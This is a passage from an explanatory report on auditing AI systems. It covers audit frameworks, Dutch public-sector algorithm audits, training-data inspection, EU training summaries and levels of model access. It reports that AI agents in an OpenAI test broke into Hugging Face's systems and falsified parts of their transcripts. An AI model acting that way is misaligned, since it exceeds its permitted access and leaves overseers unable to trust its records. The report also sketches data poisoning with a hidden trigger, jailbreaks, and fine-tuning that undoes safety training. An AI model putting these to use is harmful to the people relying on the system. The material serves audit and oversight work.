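Amsterdam had done much of what a well-known framework for internal audits recommends. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), most of whom worked at Google, designed the framework to find problems before launch. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, they describe the work as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". Outside auditors tend to arrive after a product has affected people, and often see only its outputs. Internal auditors can see training data and unfinished versions, and can advise the company to abandon the product.

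The framework has five stages, which *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* illustrates with an imaginary consultancy and its two clients. One client wants a tool to screen for child abuse, and the other wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles.

In the first stage, scoping, the auditors establish what the product is for and which principles apply to it. The product team supplies its requirements document and a statement of its principles. The auditors write an ethical review with help from independent experts and marginalised groups. They also write a social impact assessment that identifies possible harms and rates their severity. They do little work on the software itself at this stage.

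In the next stage, mapping, the auditors record who is working on the product, draw a map of the development process, review old records and interview the engineers. Interviews can bring out choices that nobody wrote down, such as whether a false alarm is worse than a miss. The auditors also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering for listing how a design could fail and what would follow. If the child-abuse tool raises a false alarm, a family may be split up, and if it misses a case, a child may die. The photo booth could exclude autistic people, or people from cultures where a smile is too informal for a photograph.

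The third stage is artifact collection, in which the auditors work through a checklist of documents that should exist. Two of these are now common in AI. A model card describes how a model was built, what it is for and how well it works for different groups. A datasheet describes what a dataset contains and how it was collected. The photo booth's datasheet would show that about 78% of the faces belonged to people aged 45 or under. If documents are missing, the auditors can make the team write them. They can also write the documents themselves, but they would then be judging their own work.

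In testing, the auditors choose inputs that are likely to make the system fail. They enter the results in a chart that rates each risk as high, medium or low.

The last stage is reflection. The auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree with the engineers on a plan to reduce the risks. They put all the records in a design history file, an idea from medical devices, so that somebody can reconstruct the important decisions later. They then summarise the file in a report. The photo booth might go ahead with more varied training data and a button that lets customers opt in. The company might delay or cancel the child-abuse tool.

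This is a useful guide to the evidence a company should keep. But both cases are invented, so they can't show that the framework makes products safer. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share their employer's interests, and these auditors apply the company's own standard. The framework also applies mostly before launch, and Smart Check looked good until it launched.

### Three layers for language models

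The framework assumes that the auditors know what the product is for. A language model may end up in a tutoring app, a law firm and a city's benefits chatbot, and its developer may not have heard of any of them. *Auditing large language models* (2023) therefore divides the work into three kinds of audit:

- Governance audits examine the developer. The auditors review how it manages quality and risk, assemble a dated record of how it built the model, and map who is responsible for what. They need access to documents, premises and staff. The full report goes to the company's directors, and regulators and customers may get parts of it.
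- Model audits examine the model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it to a product. The auditors test general properties, such as performance, robustness to unexpected inputs, truthfulness and how easily someone could extract personal data from it. They need the same access to the model and its training data as the developer has.
- Application audits examine a product built on the model. The auditors check that its purpose is lawful and fits the uses that the developer intended, then study its effects before and after launch. They can usually do this with public information and the product's inputs and outputs.

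For the benefits chatbot, a model audit might include TruthfulQA, a test with 817 questions in 38 subject areas. A high score would not show that the chatbot gives correct answers about housing benefit, so an application auditor would have to test that separately. Testing for discrimination also belongs mostly in application audits, because what counts as unjust depends on the setting and the country's law.

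The layers are meant to inform one another. The model audit produces a list of weaknesses, and the application auditor checks that the city took them into account. The chatbot's logs go back to the developer, and the governance auditor checks that the developer acts on them. Without this last check, a city could keep reporting the same fault without the developer fixing it.

*Auditing large language models* proposes making governance and model audits compulsory and using application audits more selectively, because there are so many products. This is practical, but it leaves gaps in the auditing of applications, where people are most likely to get hurt. The scheme also depends on developers cooperating with their auditors, and the paper acknowledges reasonable doubts about how independent those auditors can be.

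### Can a good process produce a bad system?

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, call for a body to set audit standards and argue that auditors should "audit the process, not just the product". They give several reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. Someone can tamper with training data without leaving a visible trace in the model. Tests can't establish whether a company had permission to use its data, or what it did to exclude copyrighted work. Regulators of medicines and nuclear power oversee the whole design process because nobody can tell whether a medicine or a power plant is safe just by looking at the end result.

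Some product tests also have to happen during development. A model's abilities may jump partway through training, so auditors may need to examine unfinished versions. If a developer plans to let customers retrain a model, the auditor should test the model as it was before safety training, because customers can undo that training.

The opposite danger is excellent paperwork for a bad system. De Zwart thought Smart Check was an example, and told the journalists that the city had "used all the tools in the responsible-AI tool kit" on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". Documents also can't reveal a mistake that their writers didn't notice. The Dutch probation service used an algorithm called OXREC to help estimate whether suspects and convicted people would reoffend. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that the service had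 swapped the formulas for the two groups since 2018. The service used algorithms in some 44,000 cases a year. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), a press release from the justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), reports that OXREC misjudged the risk in about a quarter of the recommendations. An auditor could have found the swap by recalculating a few scores by hand.

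De Zwart's criticism is strongest at the design stage, where the city consulted the people most affected and then overruled them. It is weaker for the later stages, because Amsterdam had set measurable aims, tested the model against them in real conditions and had an official who was willing to cancel it. The probation service had none of these safeguards in practice, and judges received its faulty estimates for years. So a process audit is more useful if auditors ask for evidence that the process can stop a bad system, such as a list of launches that managers delayed or refused.

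Manheim and colleagues make a similar point about audits. If a company can quietly repair each fault the auditor finds and then receive a clean report, the audit has become part of product development. They want auditors to report serious faults even after the company has fixed them. They also treat it as a warning sign if a company has no record of finding safety failures itself before the audit.

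### The Dutch government's algorithms

Amsterdam's project was one of many in the Dutch public sector, and the national auditor, the Netherlands Court of Audit, has examined some of the others. It developed an audit framework in *Understanding algorithms* (2021) because the government had no set of basic requirements for its algorithms. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it applied the framework to nine algorithms that were in use. It chose them for their effect on the public, their risk and their variety. Some were simple, such as the one that matches traffic fines to number plates.

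Three of the nine met all the requirements. They were the traffic-fine algorithm, one that decides whether drivers are medically fit and one that checks benefit payments. The other six failed for different reasons:

- The police did not check their Crime Anticipation System, which forecasts where and when crime is likely, for bias.
- The migration directorate had outsourced its algorithm without agreeing who was responsible for what.
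- The identity-data office had done the same, and could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly.
- The agencies behind housing benefit, state pensions and a Covid-19 support scheme had weak controls on their computer systems.

Most of these are faults in how an organisation runs an algorithm, and tests of the software alone would have missed them. They are also mostly evidence of risk. The Court reported that the office had no way of knowing whether the passport algorithm discriminated, but it did not report that the algorithm did so.

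The Court marked the police down for not having a data protection assessment for the crime-forecasting system, because its framework used the general privacy law instead of the separate law for the police. In a ministerial answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of parliament, the government objected that the law did not require such an assessment. The objection may be right about the law, but it doesn't answer the finding about bias. The police retired the system in December 2025 after their own evaluation, according to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*.

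Switching an algorithm off has drawbacks too. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) gives the example of the Social Insurance Bank, which stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets. Its staff then had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

Two years later the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems, many of them experiments. *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that the organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half of these systems. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether performance met expectations, in some cases because nobody had set a goal against which an auditor could compare the results. Only 5% of the systems were in the public register, where outsiders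 might have found them and asked about them.

The Netherlands Court of Audit has continued to examine individual algorithms. Its audit of the justice ministry for 2025, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, checked 48 risks in iTrechter, police software that searches data from sources such as number-plate cameras for patterns linked to crime. The police at least partly controlled most of the risks. They had to justify each pattern, and a public prosecutor had to approve it. But the motorway team that the Court studied did not record what happened after the software picked out a car, so nobody could say how many of these alerts officers had followed up or how many had led to anything.

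### Why an audit expires

An audit describes a system at one point in time. *Auditing large language models* found in 2023 that most AI audits were what it calls snapshot audits, which are done once or at intervals. A snapshot can become outdated in three ways.

The developer may change the system. Manheim and colleagues point out that in less than a year ChatGPT got a new underlying model, then the ability to read images, then the ability to create them. An audit of the first version would have covered none of this. Small updates matter too, because everything in a trained model is connected, and an improvement in one place can do damage in another, as the parents in Amsterdam could have discovered. Suppose a company updates its model every two weeks, and each update has a 2% chance of introducing a fault that would make it fail the audit. After a year of 26 updates, the chance of at least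 one such fault is 41%:

1 − 0.98²⁶ ≈ 0.41

Other people may change what surrounds the model. In early 2023 outsiders released AutoGPT, a program that used language models to carry out plans with many steps. Auditors who had examined the same models as text generators had not tested for that. Finally, the population may change. A hospital's sepsis predictor may get worse because the hospital starts treating older patients, even if nobody changes the software.

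Continuous auditing means monitoring a system's performance while people use it. In the simplest form, a program compares the system's outputs with preset limits and alerts someone when the outputs fall outside them. For Smart Check, such a program could have tracked the share of applicants wrongly flagged in each group and alerted someone within weeks of a reversal. It could not have replaced the earlier audits, because somebody still had to decide which groups to track and how large a gap to tolerate.

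Monitoring also needs a supply of correct answers. The iTrechter team could not monitor its success rate because it didn't record outcomes. If staff check only the cases that a system flags, they will never find the ones it missed, so they also need to check a random sample of the others. Frequent checking also produces false alarms. If an auditor compares five pairs of groups every week at the usual 5% standard of significance, chance alone will produce about 13 alarms a year. The auditor can set a stricter standard, but will then be slower to notice a real change.

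Companies usually run this monitoring themselves, since they have the logs. Manheim and colleagues criticise OpenAI's version because the company had not committed to reporting the results regularly. An outside auditor can address part of the problem by testing the monitor, for example by feeding it faulty outputs and seeing whether anyone responds.

Simpler precautions also help. The Dutch identity-data office told the Netherlands Court of Audit (2022) that its supplier may not change the passport-photo algorithm without the office's knowledge, so the office at least knows when to test it again. Police may use an iTrechter pattern for no more than a year. An audit report could set similar limits by naming the version the auditor examined, the date the conclusion expires and the changes that would end it sooner.

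## How are the data inspected?

An auditor may know exactly which version of a system they are examining but not what data it was trained on. The data need a separate inspection because tests of a finished model can't show whether the company had permission to use the data, and may not reveal tampering. For example, someone could take a few hundred scans, add a small mark to one corner of each, label them all "healthy", and put them in the training data of a hospital's scan-reading tool. The model might learn to call any scan with that mark healthy, but still do well on every test that didn't include the mark.

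Auditors need to inspect test data too, because faults in the data make the test results misleading. Birhane and colleagues separate audits of training and benchmark datasets from audits of products and models because the two kinds of audit tend to use different methods.

### Origin and permission

The auditor traces each part of the data back to its source and checks the terms on which the company got it. For a scan-reading tool, the auditor asks for the agreement with each hospital that supplied scans and checks that it covers a commercial product as well as research. The data fail if the terms forbid the use, or if nobody can show where a substantial part of the data came from. Without an agreement, the company can't meet a criterion that requires evidence of permission, even if it collected the scans lawfully.

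This is harder for language models, because people repeatedly copy, combine and re-release text datasets. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 44 popular collections containing 1,858 datasets. Developers use these datasets for fine-tuning, which is further training that can, for example, teach a model to follow instructions. For each dataset, reviewers gathered all the licences reported online and looked for one that the creators had given to the data rather than to the accompanying code. They then recorded whether it allowed commercial use, required credit, or required adapted versions to keep the same licence. If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest terms.

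The sites where developers find these datasets listed no licence for 69% to 72% of them. The review reduced this to 31%. Of the 432 datasets that the reviewers classed as limited to non-commercial or academic use, Hugging Face, one of the main sites, listed 122 as open to commercial use. People who upload datasets often mistake the code's licence for the data's.

Some of these classifications are debatable. The reviewers counted OpenAI's terms, which forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, as a non-commercial licence. But the terms are a contract and may not bind people who got the data from somebody else. More importantly, the reviewers recorded the licences that the datasets' creators reported, without checking whether the creators had the right to grant them. Someone can compile a million forum posts and attach a permissive licence without asking the people who wrote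 them. The audit is therefore strong evidence that licence labels on hosting sites are unreliable, but it can't show how much of the data is lawful to use.

### Coverage of the people affected

The auditor compares the people in the data with the people the system will affect. If a quarter of a hospital's patients are over 80 but they provide only 5% of the test scans, a test of 1,000 scans includes just 50 of theirs. Even if the tool made no mistakes on those 50, its true error rate for patients over 80 could still be almost 6%. The data fail the inspection if they leave out an affected group or include too few of its members to show how well the system works for them.

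Inspecting the coverage of text data includes checking which languages it contains. Mahari and colleagues scored each country by multiplying the share of its people who speak each language by the number of datasets containing that language, then adding up the results. If 60% of a country's people speak a language found in 10 datasets and 50% speak one found in 4, the score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 8. English-speaking and western European countries scored highest, and many countries in Asia, Africa and South America scored very low. The score may understate the gap, because a dataset counts equally whether it has ten sentences in a language or ten million. Text in the languages of poorer countries also came almost entirely from North American or European creators and websites.

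### Label quality

A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "urgent" for a scan. To check labels, the auditor asks qualified people to label a random sample again without seeing the original answers. The data fail if they contain enough wrong labels to change a conclusion based on the data, and even a few can do this.

Suppose a test has 1,000 scans, 5% of the labels are wrong, and a tool's measured accuracy is 95%. A perfect tool's answers would differ from all 50 wrong labels, so it would score 95%. A tool that repeated all 50 mistakes and was right about 900 of the other 950 scans would also score 95%, though its true accuracy would be 90%. The tool's true accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 90% to 100%.

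Label errors can also put two close models in the wrong order, as in this invented example.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the 950 correct labels | 920 | 935 |
| Agrees with the 50 wrong labels | 30 | 10 |
| Measured accuracy | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Right about the 50 mislabelled scans | 20 | 40 |
| True accuracy | 94.0% | 97.5% |

Model A appears half a point better but is really three and a half points worse. It ranks higher because it repeats more of the labellers' mistakes, which it could have learned if the same people labelled the training data. If both models repeated the same number of mistakes, their ranking would be correct.

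Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten standard test sets of images, text and sound. A program compared each label with a model's predictions, taking into account that people confuse some categories more than others (a tiger is more likely to be labelled "cheetah" than "CD player"). It flagged the most doubtful labels, and five paid online workers reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest datasets, where only a sample was reviewed. The researchers counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

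On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged errors. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% in QuickDraw, a set of sketches. In ImageNet, a set of photographs, they found 2,916 errors in 50,000 labels, or 5.8%. The true rates are probably higher, because nobody checked the labels that the program didn't flag. "Error" is used broadly here, since a majority of workers agreed on one better label for only 1,428 of the ImageNet errors. For the rest, they thought both labels fitted, thought neither did, or couldn't agree.

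In the two test sets the researchers studied further, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models. However, larger models repeated the wrong labels more often than smaller ones. When the researchers increased the share of mislabelled images in ImageNet by 6%, the small model ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels. This happened only after they made the test set worse, so it is better evidence about messy company data than about famous benchmarks. An auditor who is given a company's own test set should therefore relabel a sample before comparing models on it.

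### Stand-ins for protected traits

Deleting the column for race or sex doesn't remove everything that reveals it. To find stand-ins, the auditor can train a simple model to predict the trait from the remaining columns. If half the applicants in a hiring dataset are women and the model predicts applicants' sex correctly 85% of the time, the other columns still reveal a great deal about sex. The auditor then finds the columns responsible, such as career breaks or membership of a women's sports club, and retrains the hiring tool without them to see whose results change. Amsterdam's Smart Check did not use nationality, but its first version still flagged a much larger share of non-Dutch applicants, so some of the facts it used must have been related to nationality.

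The data fail if a column puts one group at a disadvantage and the company can't show that it helps enough with the task to justify this. A column can be related to a protected trait and still pass. Years of experience, for example, may differ between men and women but still matter for the job. The auditor should also check what the model predicts, since the health-risk algorithm used cost as a stand-in for need. All these checks require records of the protected trait, so a company that avoids recording race in order to be fair may be unable to check whether it treats racial groups fairly.

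### Overlap between training and test data

A test is supposed to show how a model handles cases it hasn't seen. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 200 of which were also in the training data. If the model answers 98% of those correctly and 70% of the other 800, its score is 75.6%, but it will probably get only about 70% of new questions right.

The auditor searches both sets for identical items, then for long runs of matching words or nearly identical images. With medical data, they also check whether scans of the same patient appear in both sets, because the model may recognise the patient's anatomy instead of the disease. The data fail if the overlap is large enough to change the verdict. The usual remedy is to report only the score on the clean questions. But the repeated questions may also have been easier, so memory may not explain the whole difference between 98% and 70%. Searches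 for matching words also miss paraphrases and translations, so an auditor who finds no overlap can't be certain there is none.

### Personal information

The auditor uses software to search the data for names, addresses, identity numbers and medical details, then reads a random sample by hand to see what the software missed. Deleting names from hospital records may not be enough to make them anonymous, because a date of birth and a postcode can together identify a patient. The data fail this check if they contain personal information that the company has no legal basis to use or had promised to delete.

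Samples give weak reassurance about very large datasets. If an auditor reads 3,000 documents and finds no personal information, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the documents contain any. In a dataset of a billion documents, almost a million could still contain personal information.

### Changes after collection

Data can become faulty between collection and training, so the auditor asks for a record of every version, including who changed it and why. The auditor also compares fingerprints, short codes that a program calculates from a file, to check whether the company trained its model on the dataset it had approved. Changing even one label changes the fingerprint. The data fail if nobody can explain a difference.

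A fingerprint shows only that a file has changed, so the auditor still has to find out whether the change was a correction or an attack. It doesn't reveal tampering that happened before the company took the first fingerprint. Some datasets are just lists of web addresses, and the owner of a listed page can alter it at any time.

### When the company withholds the data

All these checks assume that the auditor can see the data. Outsiders usually can't, and have to rely on documents, substitutes or statistical tests.

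Documents such as datasheets are the easiest to use, if they exist. Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documenting their data as time-consuming and optional. Each datasheet describes only one dataset, and a modern model may learn from hundreds. Mahari and colleagues therefore built a tool that produces a combined record of sources and licences, much like a bibliography. Even a complete record may leave out how people made their choices. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that documentation presents a messy, improvised process as a tidy story afterwards, so readers can't see which decisions they might have challenged.

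Auditors can inspect real data by using public datasets as substitutes for a company's own. According to Birhane and colleagues, many auditors study open datasets and try to generalise to the industry. They can learn which kinds of fault are common in web text this way, but not whether a particular company removed them, so the company can always reply that its own data are cleaner.

Auditors use a membership test to assess whether a particular record was in the training data. Language models assign a probability to each word, and they tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. The auditor compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text in question with those it assigns to similar text that can't have been in the training data, perhaps because it was written after the data was collected. The difference is often small, because the training data may have included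 each document only once among trillions of words.

Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 articles, of which 1,000 were in the training data. The test flags 20% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,000, giving 200 correct flags and 450 wrong ones. The publisher therefore can't rely on a flag for any single article, but the total shows that the developer used some of them. If the developer had used none, the test would flag about 500, give or take 40 or so, and 650 is far too many to be due to chance.

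This conclusion assumes that the test wrongly flags 5% of this publisher's articles. If its journalists write in a predictable style and the rate is actually 6.5%, the test would flag 650 articles even if the developer had used none of them. Later articles make a poor comparison because they mention new people and events, which the model would predict poorly anyway. Other sites may also have copied an article, so even a correct flag doesn't show that the developer took it from the publisher.

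A publisher can get better evidence by planting a phrase in its pages. It generates 100 random phrases, publishes one chosen at random and keeps the other 99 secret. If a model never trained on the published phrase, there is a 1% chance that it will assign that phrase the highest probability of the 100. The random choice makes the comparison fair, as the random assignment of names did in the résumé experiment. But the publisher has to plant the phrase before the developer collects the data, and may have to repeat it on many pages for the model to learn it. A negative result is weak evidence that the developer didn't use the pages, since the model may have trained on them without memorizing the phrase.

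### The EU's public summary of training content

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, though they have until August 2027 for models that were already on the market. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The developer names the large public datasets it used and describes the rest. It says whether it used licensed data, its customers' data or text written by other AI models. If it collected pages from the web, it names its crawlers (the programs that fetch the pages) and lists the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken, though smaller companies can list fewer.

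If a newspaper's domain is on the list, the developer has acknowledged using content from it. An auditor with inside access can check the summary's claims against the company's records.

But if the newspaper's domain isn't on the list, the auditor learns very little, because the developer can leave out 90% of the domains it used. The summary doesn't have to identify individual articles or books. For the amount of text, the developer ticks one of three boxes, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that academics had promoted data disclosures as nutrition facts for AI. A nutrition label states how much fat and salt a food contains, but the summary doesn't have to state how much of the data came from each source, because the European Commission wanted to protect trade secrets. The summary also doesn't cover errors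 in the data's labels, overlap with tests or tampering.

Large developers were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI in January 2026. They scored the five documents they did find on up to 242 points each. The best was for Apertus, a Swiss family of models. The worst, for Microsoft's Phi-4, wasn't labelled as an EU summary. In it, Microsoft answered one question about data sources by saying that it follows the law on personal information.

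The AI Accountability Lab's website *GPAI Training Transparency*, which continues this work, had found 80 summaries by the autumn, and 46 models that seemed to need one but didn't have one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got C+ and C. These grades show how fully and clearly a developer filled in the form. The graders couldn't compare the answers with the training data, so a developer that left out an embarrassing dataset could still get an A.

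The Commission's AI Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It will not check whether the developer used a particular work. The office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests included questions about copyright.

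Rights holders therefore still have to find their own evidence. In the first case about generative AI and copyright to reach the EU's Court of Justice, the publisher Like Company sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the court that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, so the questions about training were hypothetical. He accepted that the chatbot had presumably retrieved the articles to answer users' questions. The EU summary doesn't have to cover material that a model only retrieves, so the publisher could not have learned about this use even from a perfect summary.

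## How is the model inspected, and what does each kind of access reveal?

An auditor has to examine a model to find out what it does with a new input, because even a complete record of its training data wouldn't show this. What they can learn depends on how much access the company gives them. Suppose two auditors examine the hospital's scan-reading tool. The first can only send it scans and read the answers, while the second can also study the calculations behind each answer and retrain a copy. Both might report no faults, but the second auditor would have ruled out more possible faults.

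### Four kinds of access

Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, take three terms from software testing and add a fourth:

- Black-box access: the auditor chooses inputs, sends them to the system and studies the outputs.
- Grey-box access: the auditor also sees some of what happens inside, such as the probability the model gave to each possible answer.
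- White-box access: the auditor sees everything inside the model and can change it. This includes its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the numbers it calculates while working on a particular input).
- Outside-the-box access: the auditor sees material about how the company built and uses the system, such as code, training data, documents and the results of internal tests.

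Outside-the-box access is independent of the other three kinds. An auditor could have all of a model's weights without seeing any of the company's documents, or have every document without being able to run the model.

Koshiyama and colleagues instead describe seven levels of access, which add information about the model and its training data in a fixed order.

| Level | What the auditor gets | In Casper and colleagues' terms |
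|---|---|---|
| 1. Process access | Checklists and documents, but no use of the model | Some outside-the-box |
| 2. Model access | Can send the model invented inputs | Black-box |
| 3. Input access | Also has the inputs from the training data | Black-box, some outside-the-box |
| 4. Outcome access | Also has the correct answers for those inputs | Black-box, more outside-the-box |
| 5. Parameter control | Can also adjust the model, without knowing what type it is | Grey-box, some outside-the-box |
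| 6. Learning goal | Also knows what the training rewarded, so can retrain the model | Nearly white-box, some outside-the-box |
| 7. White-box | Knows every detail of the model and its development | White-box and outside-the-box |

Ranked levels of access are convenient for lawmakers, who can require a minimum level. Koshiyama and colleagues read the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, as requiring only Level 1, and New York City's hiring law as requiring Level 4. *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* recommends going further with hiring software, which it considers high-risk. For an audit report, the four kinds of access are more useful than ranked levels, since a company may open its files but not its model, or the reverse.

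### Testing with inputs and outputs

With black-box access, an auditor can repeat the résumé experiment on a hiring tool. They take 1,000 CVs, make two versions of each that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's, and submit both. An employer would notice two CVs identical except for the name, but software usually doesn't detect this, so the auditor can directly compare the tool's results for each pair.

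Suppose the tool treats both versions alike in 940 pairs, selects only the man's version in 40 and selects only the woman's in 20. If the tool always gives the same answer to the same CV, the name must have changed the result in the other 60 pairs. If the tool uses a language model, whose answers often vary, some of those 60 differences could be noise. But differences caused by noise should split about evenly between men and women, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would occur by chance less than one time in fifty.

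If every pair had matched, the auditor could conclude that names don't often change the result for CVs like these. The auditor still wouldn't know whether the tool penalises career breaks, because both versions of each CV had the same career.

Systematic querying means changing an input step by step to find out where the output changes. Suppose a city denies a benefit to anyone with more than €10,000 in savings. An auditor asks the city's chatbot about invented applicants who differ only in their savings and finds, without seeing any code, that it wrongly rejects people with €8,000 or more. But the answer may also depend on combinations of facts, and 40 yes-or-no facts have more than a trillion combinations. The chatbot could be wrong about self-employed single parents who have recently moved, and the auditor might never ask about one.

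In a stress test, the auditor picks inputs that are likely to cause trouble, such as blurred scans, misspelled questions or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). Casper and colleagues acknowledge that black-box attacks on language models can work very well, and that some of the most effective are prompts written by hand. Researchers can also develop an attack on an open model and then try it on a closed one. This has worked against OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. If an attack fails, the auditor can rule out only that attack, as with red-teaming.

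### What a clean result can rule out

An auditor can calculate how much reassurance a run of clean tests gives. Let p be the share of inputs on which the system fails. If the tests are independent, the chance that n of them all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

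When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is why the hospital needed about 300 urgent scans in a row without a miss to show that its tool missed fewer than 1%. With 10,000 tests and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.03%. A chatbot that answers 10 million questions a day could fail 3,000 times a day and stay within that limit. To show that it fails less than once in a million questions, an auditor would need 3 million tests without a failure.

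The formula also assumes that the auditor notices every failure. If the person or program marking the answers misses half of the failures, the limit doubles to 0.06%. The limit can rise much further if the tests are not independent. Suppose the 10,000 tests are 100 questions, each reworded in 100 ways, and the chatbot handles all versions of a question alike. The auditor then effectively has 100 tests, and the limit is 3%.

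The limit's biggest restriction is that it holds only for inputs like those tested. Suppose someone has tampered with a model's training data so that the model misbehaves whenever its input contains a certain phrase, and the phrase turns up in one ordinary conversation in a million. A test of 10,000 ordinary conversations has about a 1% chance of including it, but an attacker who knows the phrase can make the model misbehave every time. Casper and colleagues therefore say that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

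### Looking inside

Output probabilities, a common form of grey-box access, can reveal a rare failure in far fewer requests than repeated sampling. Suppose a model usually refuses to help with a cyberattack but has a one in a thousand chance of beginning its answer with "Sure". An auditor who sent the request 1,000 times would still have a 37% chance of never seeing that answer. With access to the probabilities, the auditor would notice the possibility after one request, and would then make the model continue from "Sure" to find out whether it gives any real help.

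White-box access adds gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each part of the input would alter the output. With a scan, the auditor can use them to find which way to nudge every pixel to push the answer from "urgent" to "healthy", without guessing. Text is harder because words can't be changed by tiny amounts, but researchers have found ways to use gradients there too. The prompts they generate often look like gibberish, which a human tester would be very unlikely to type.

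An auditor can also try to make a model fail by altering its activations directly, instead of searching for an input that would produce them. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can be more confident in a model that withstands these attacks, because some faults are easier to trigger by altering activations than by changing inputs. Research on these attacks is still developing.

Auditors can also train a probe, a small program that detects information in a model's activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's opinions. An auditor with black-box access can only collect conversations and look for pandering, while one with a probe can check whether the activations indicate if the user is conservative or liberal. If they don't, the model can't adapt its answers to the user's politics.

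This is a good argument if the probe is good enough, but a probe might miss information stored in a form it can't detect. Even when a probe finds a user's politics in the activations, the model may not be using them. To test whether it is, the auditor can alter the relevant activations and see whether the answer changes.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. One copy of a language model writes a description of a set of activations, and a second copy tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. The researchers train the two copies together and reward accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain real information about the activations. But the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a description could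 include false details that don't harm the reconstruction. The researchers therefore used other methods to check the findings they reported.

Further training, or fine-tuning, can bring out abilities that a model doesn't normally show. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this often leaves the knowledge in place, and researchers have undone such safety training with a small number of examples. Suppose a model scores 20% on a chemistry test, then 70% after an auditor trains it on 50 examples that contain none of the answers. It could hardly have learned that much chemistry from 50 examples, so it probably had the knowledge already. If the score stays at 20% after several serious attempts, that is much stronger evidence than the first score that the model lacks the knowledge. If the auditor trains the model more heavily, a higher score may only mean that the training taught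 it chemistry.

### Files without the model

Outside-the-box access helps auditors decide what to test. If they can read the company's own test results, they can look for faults the company didn't test for. If they can use its code, they may save weeks of work, because fine-tuning a model needs carefully chosen settings. They can also trace a fault to its cause, such as unrepresentative training data.

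Files can't replace access to the model, however, as investigators found after AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and the message board the agents had used. But they couldn't send anything to the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

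The transcripts were not fully reliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of those it evaluated. The changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out having missed better forgeries. The investigators could still reconstruct much of what had happened, but without access to the model they couldn't change one detail of the situation and run it again, which is the obvious way to find out why it happened.

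### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for an audit, even when the product's users will only have black-box access themselves. Their main reason is that an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter. A company that knows the auditor's questions can also train its model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

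Black-box testing also doesn't separate the parts of a system. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer. This matters if someone steals the model, because the thief can run it without the filter. Black-box results give engineers little help in fixing problems. They can train the model on the examples that went wrong, but the cause may remain.

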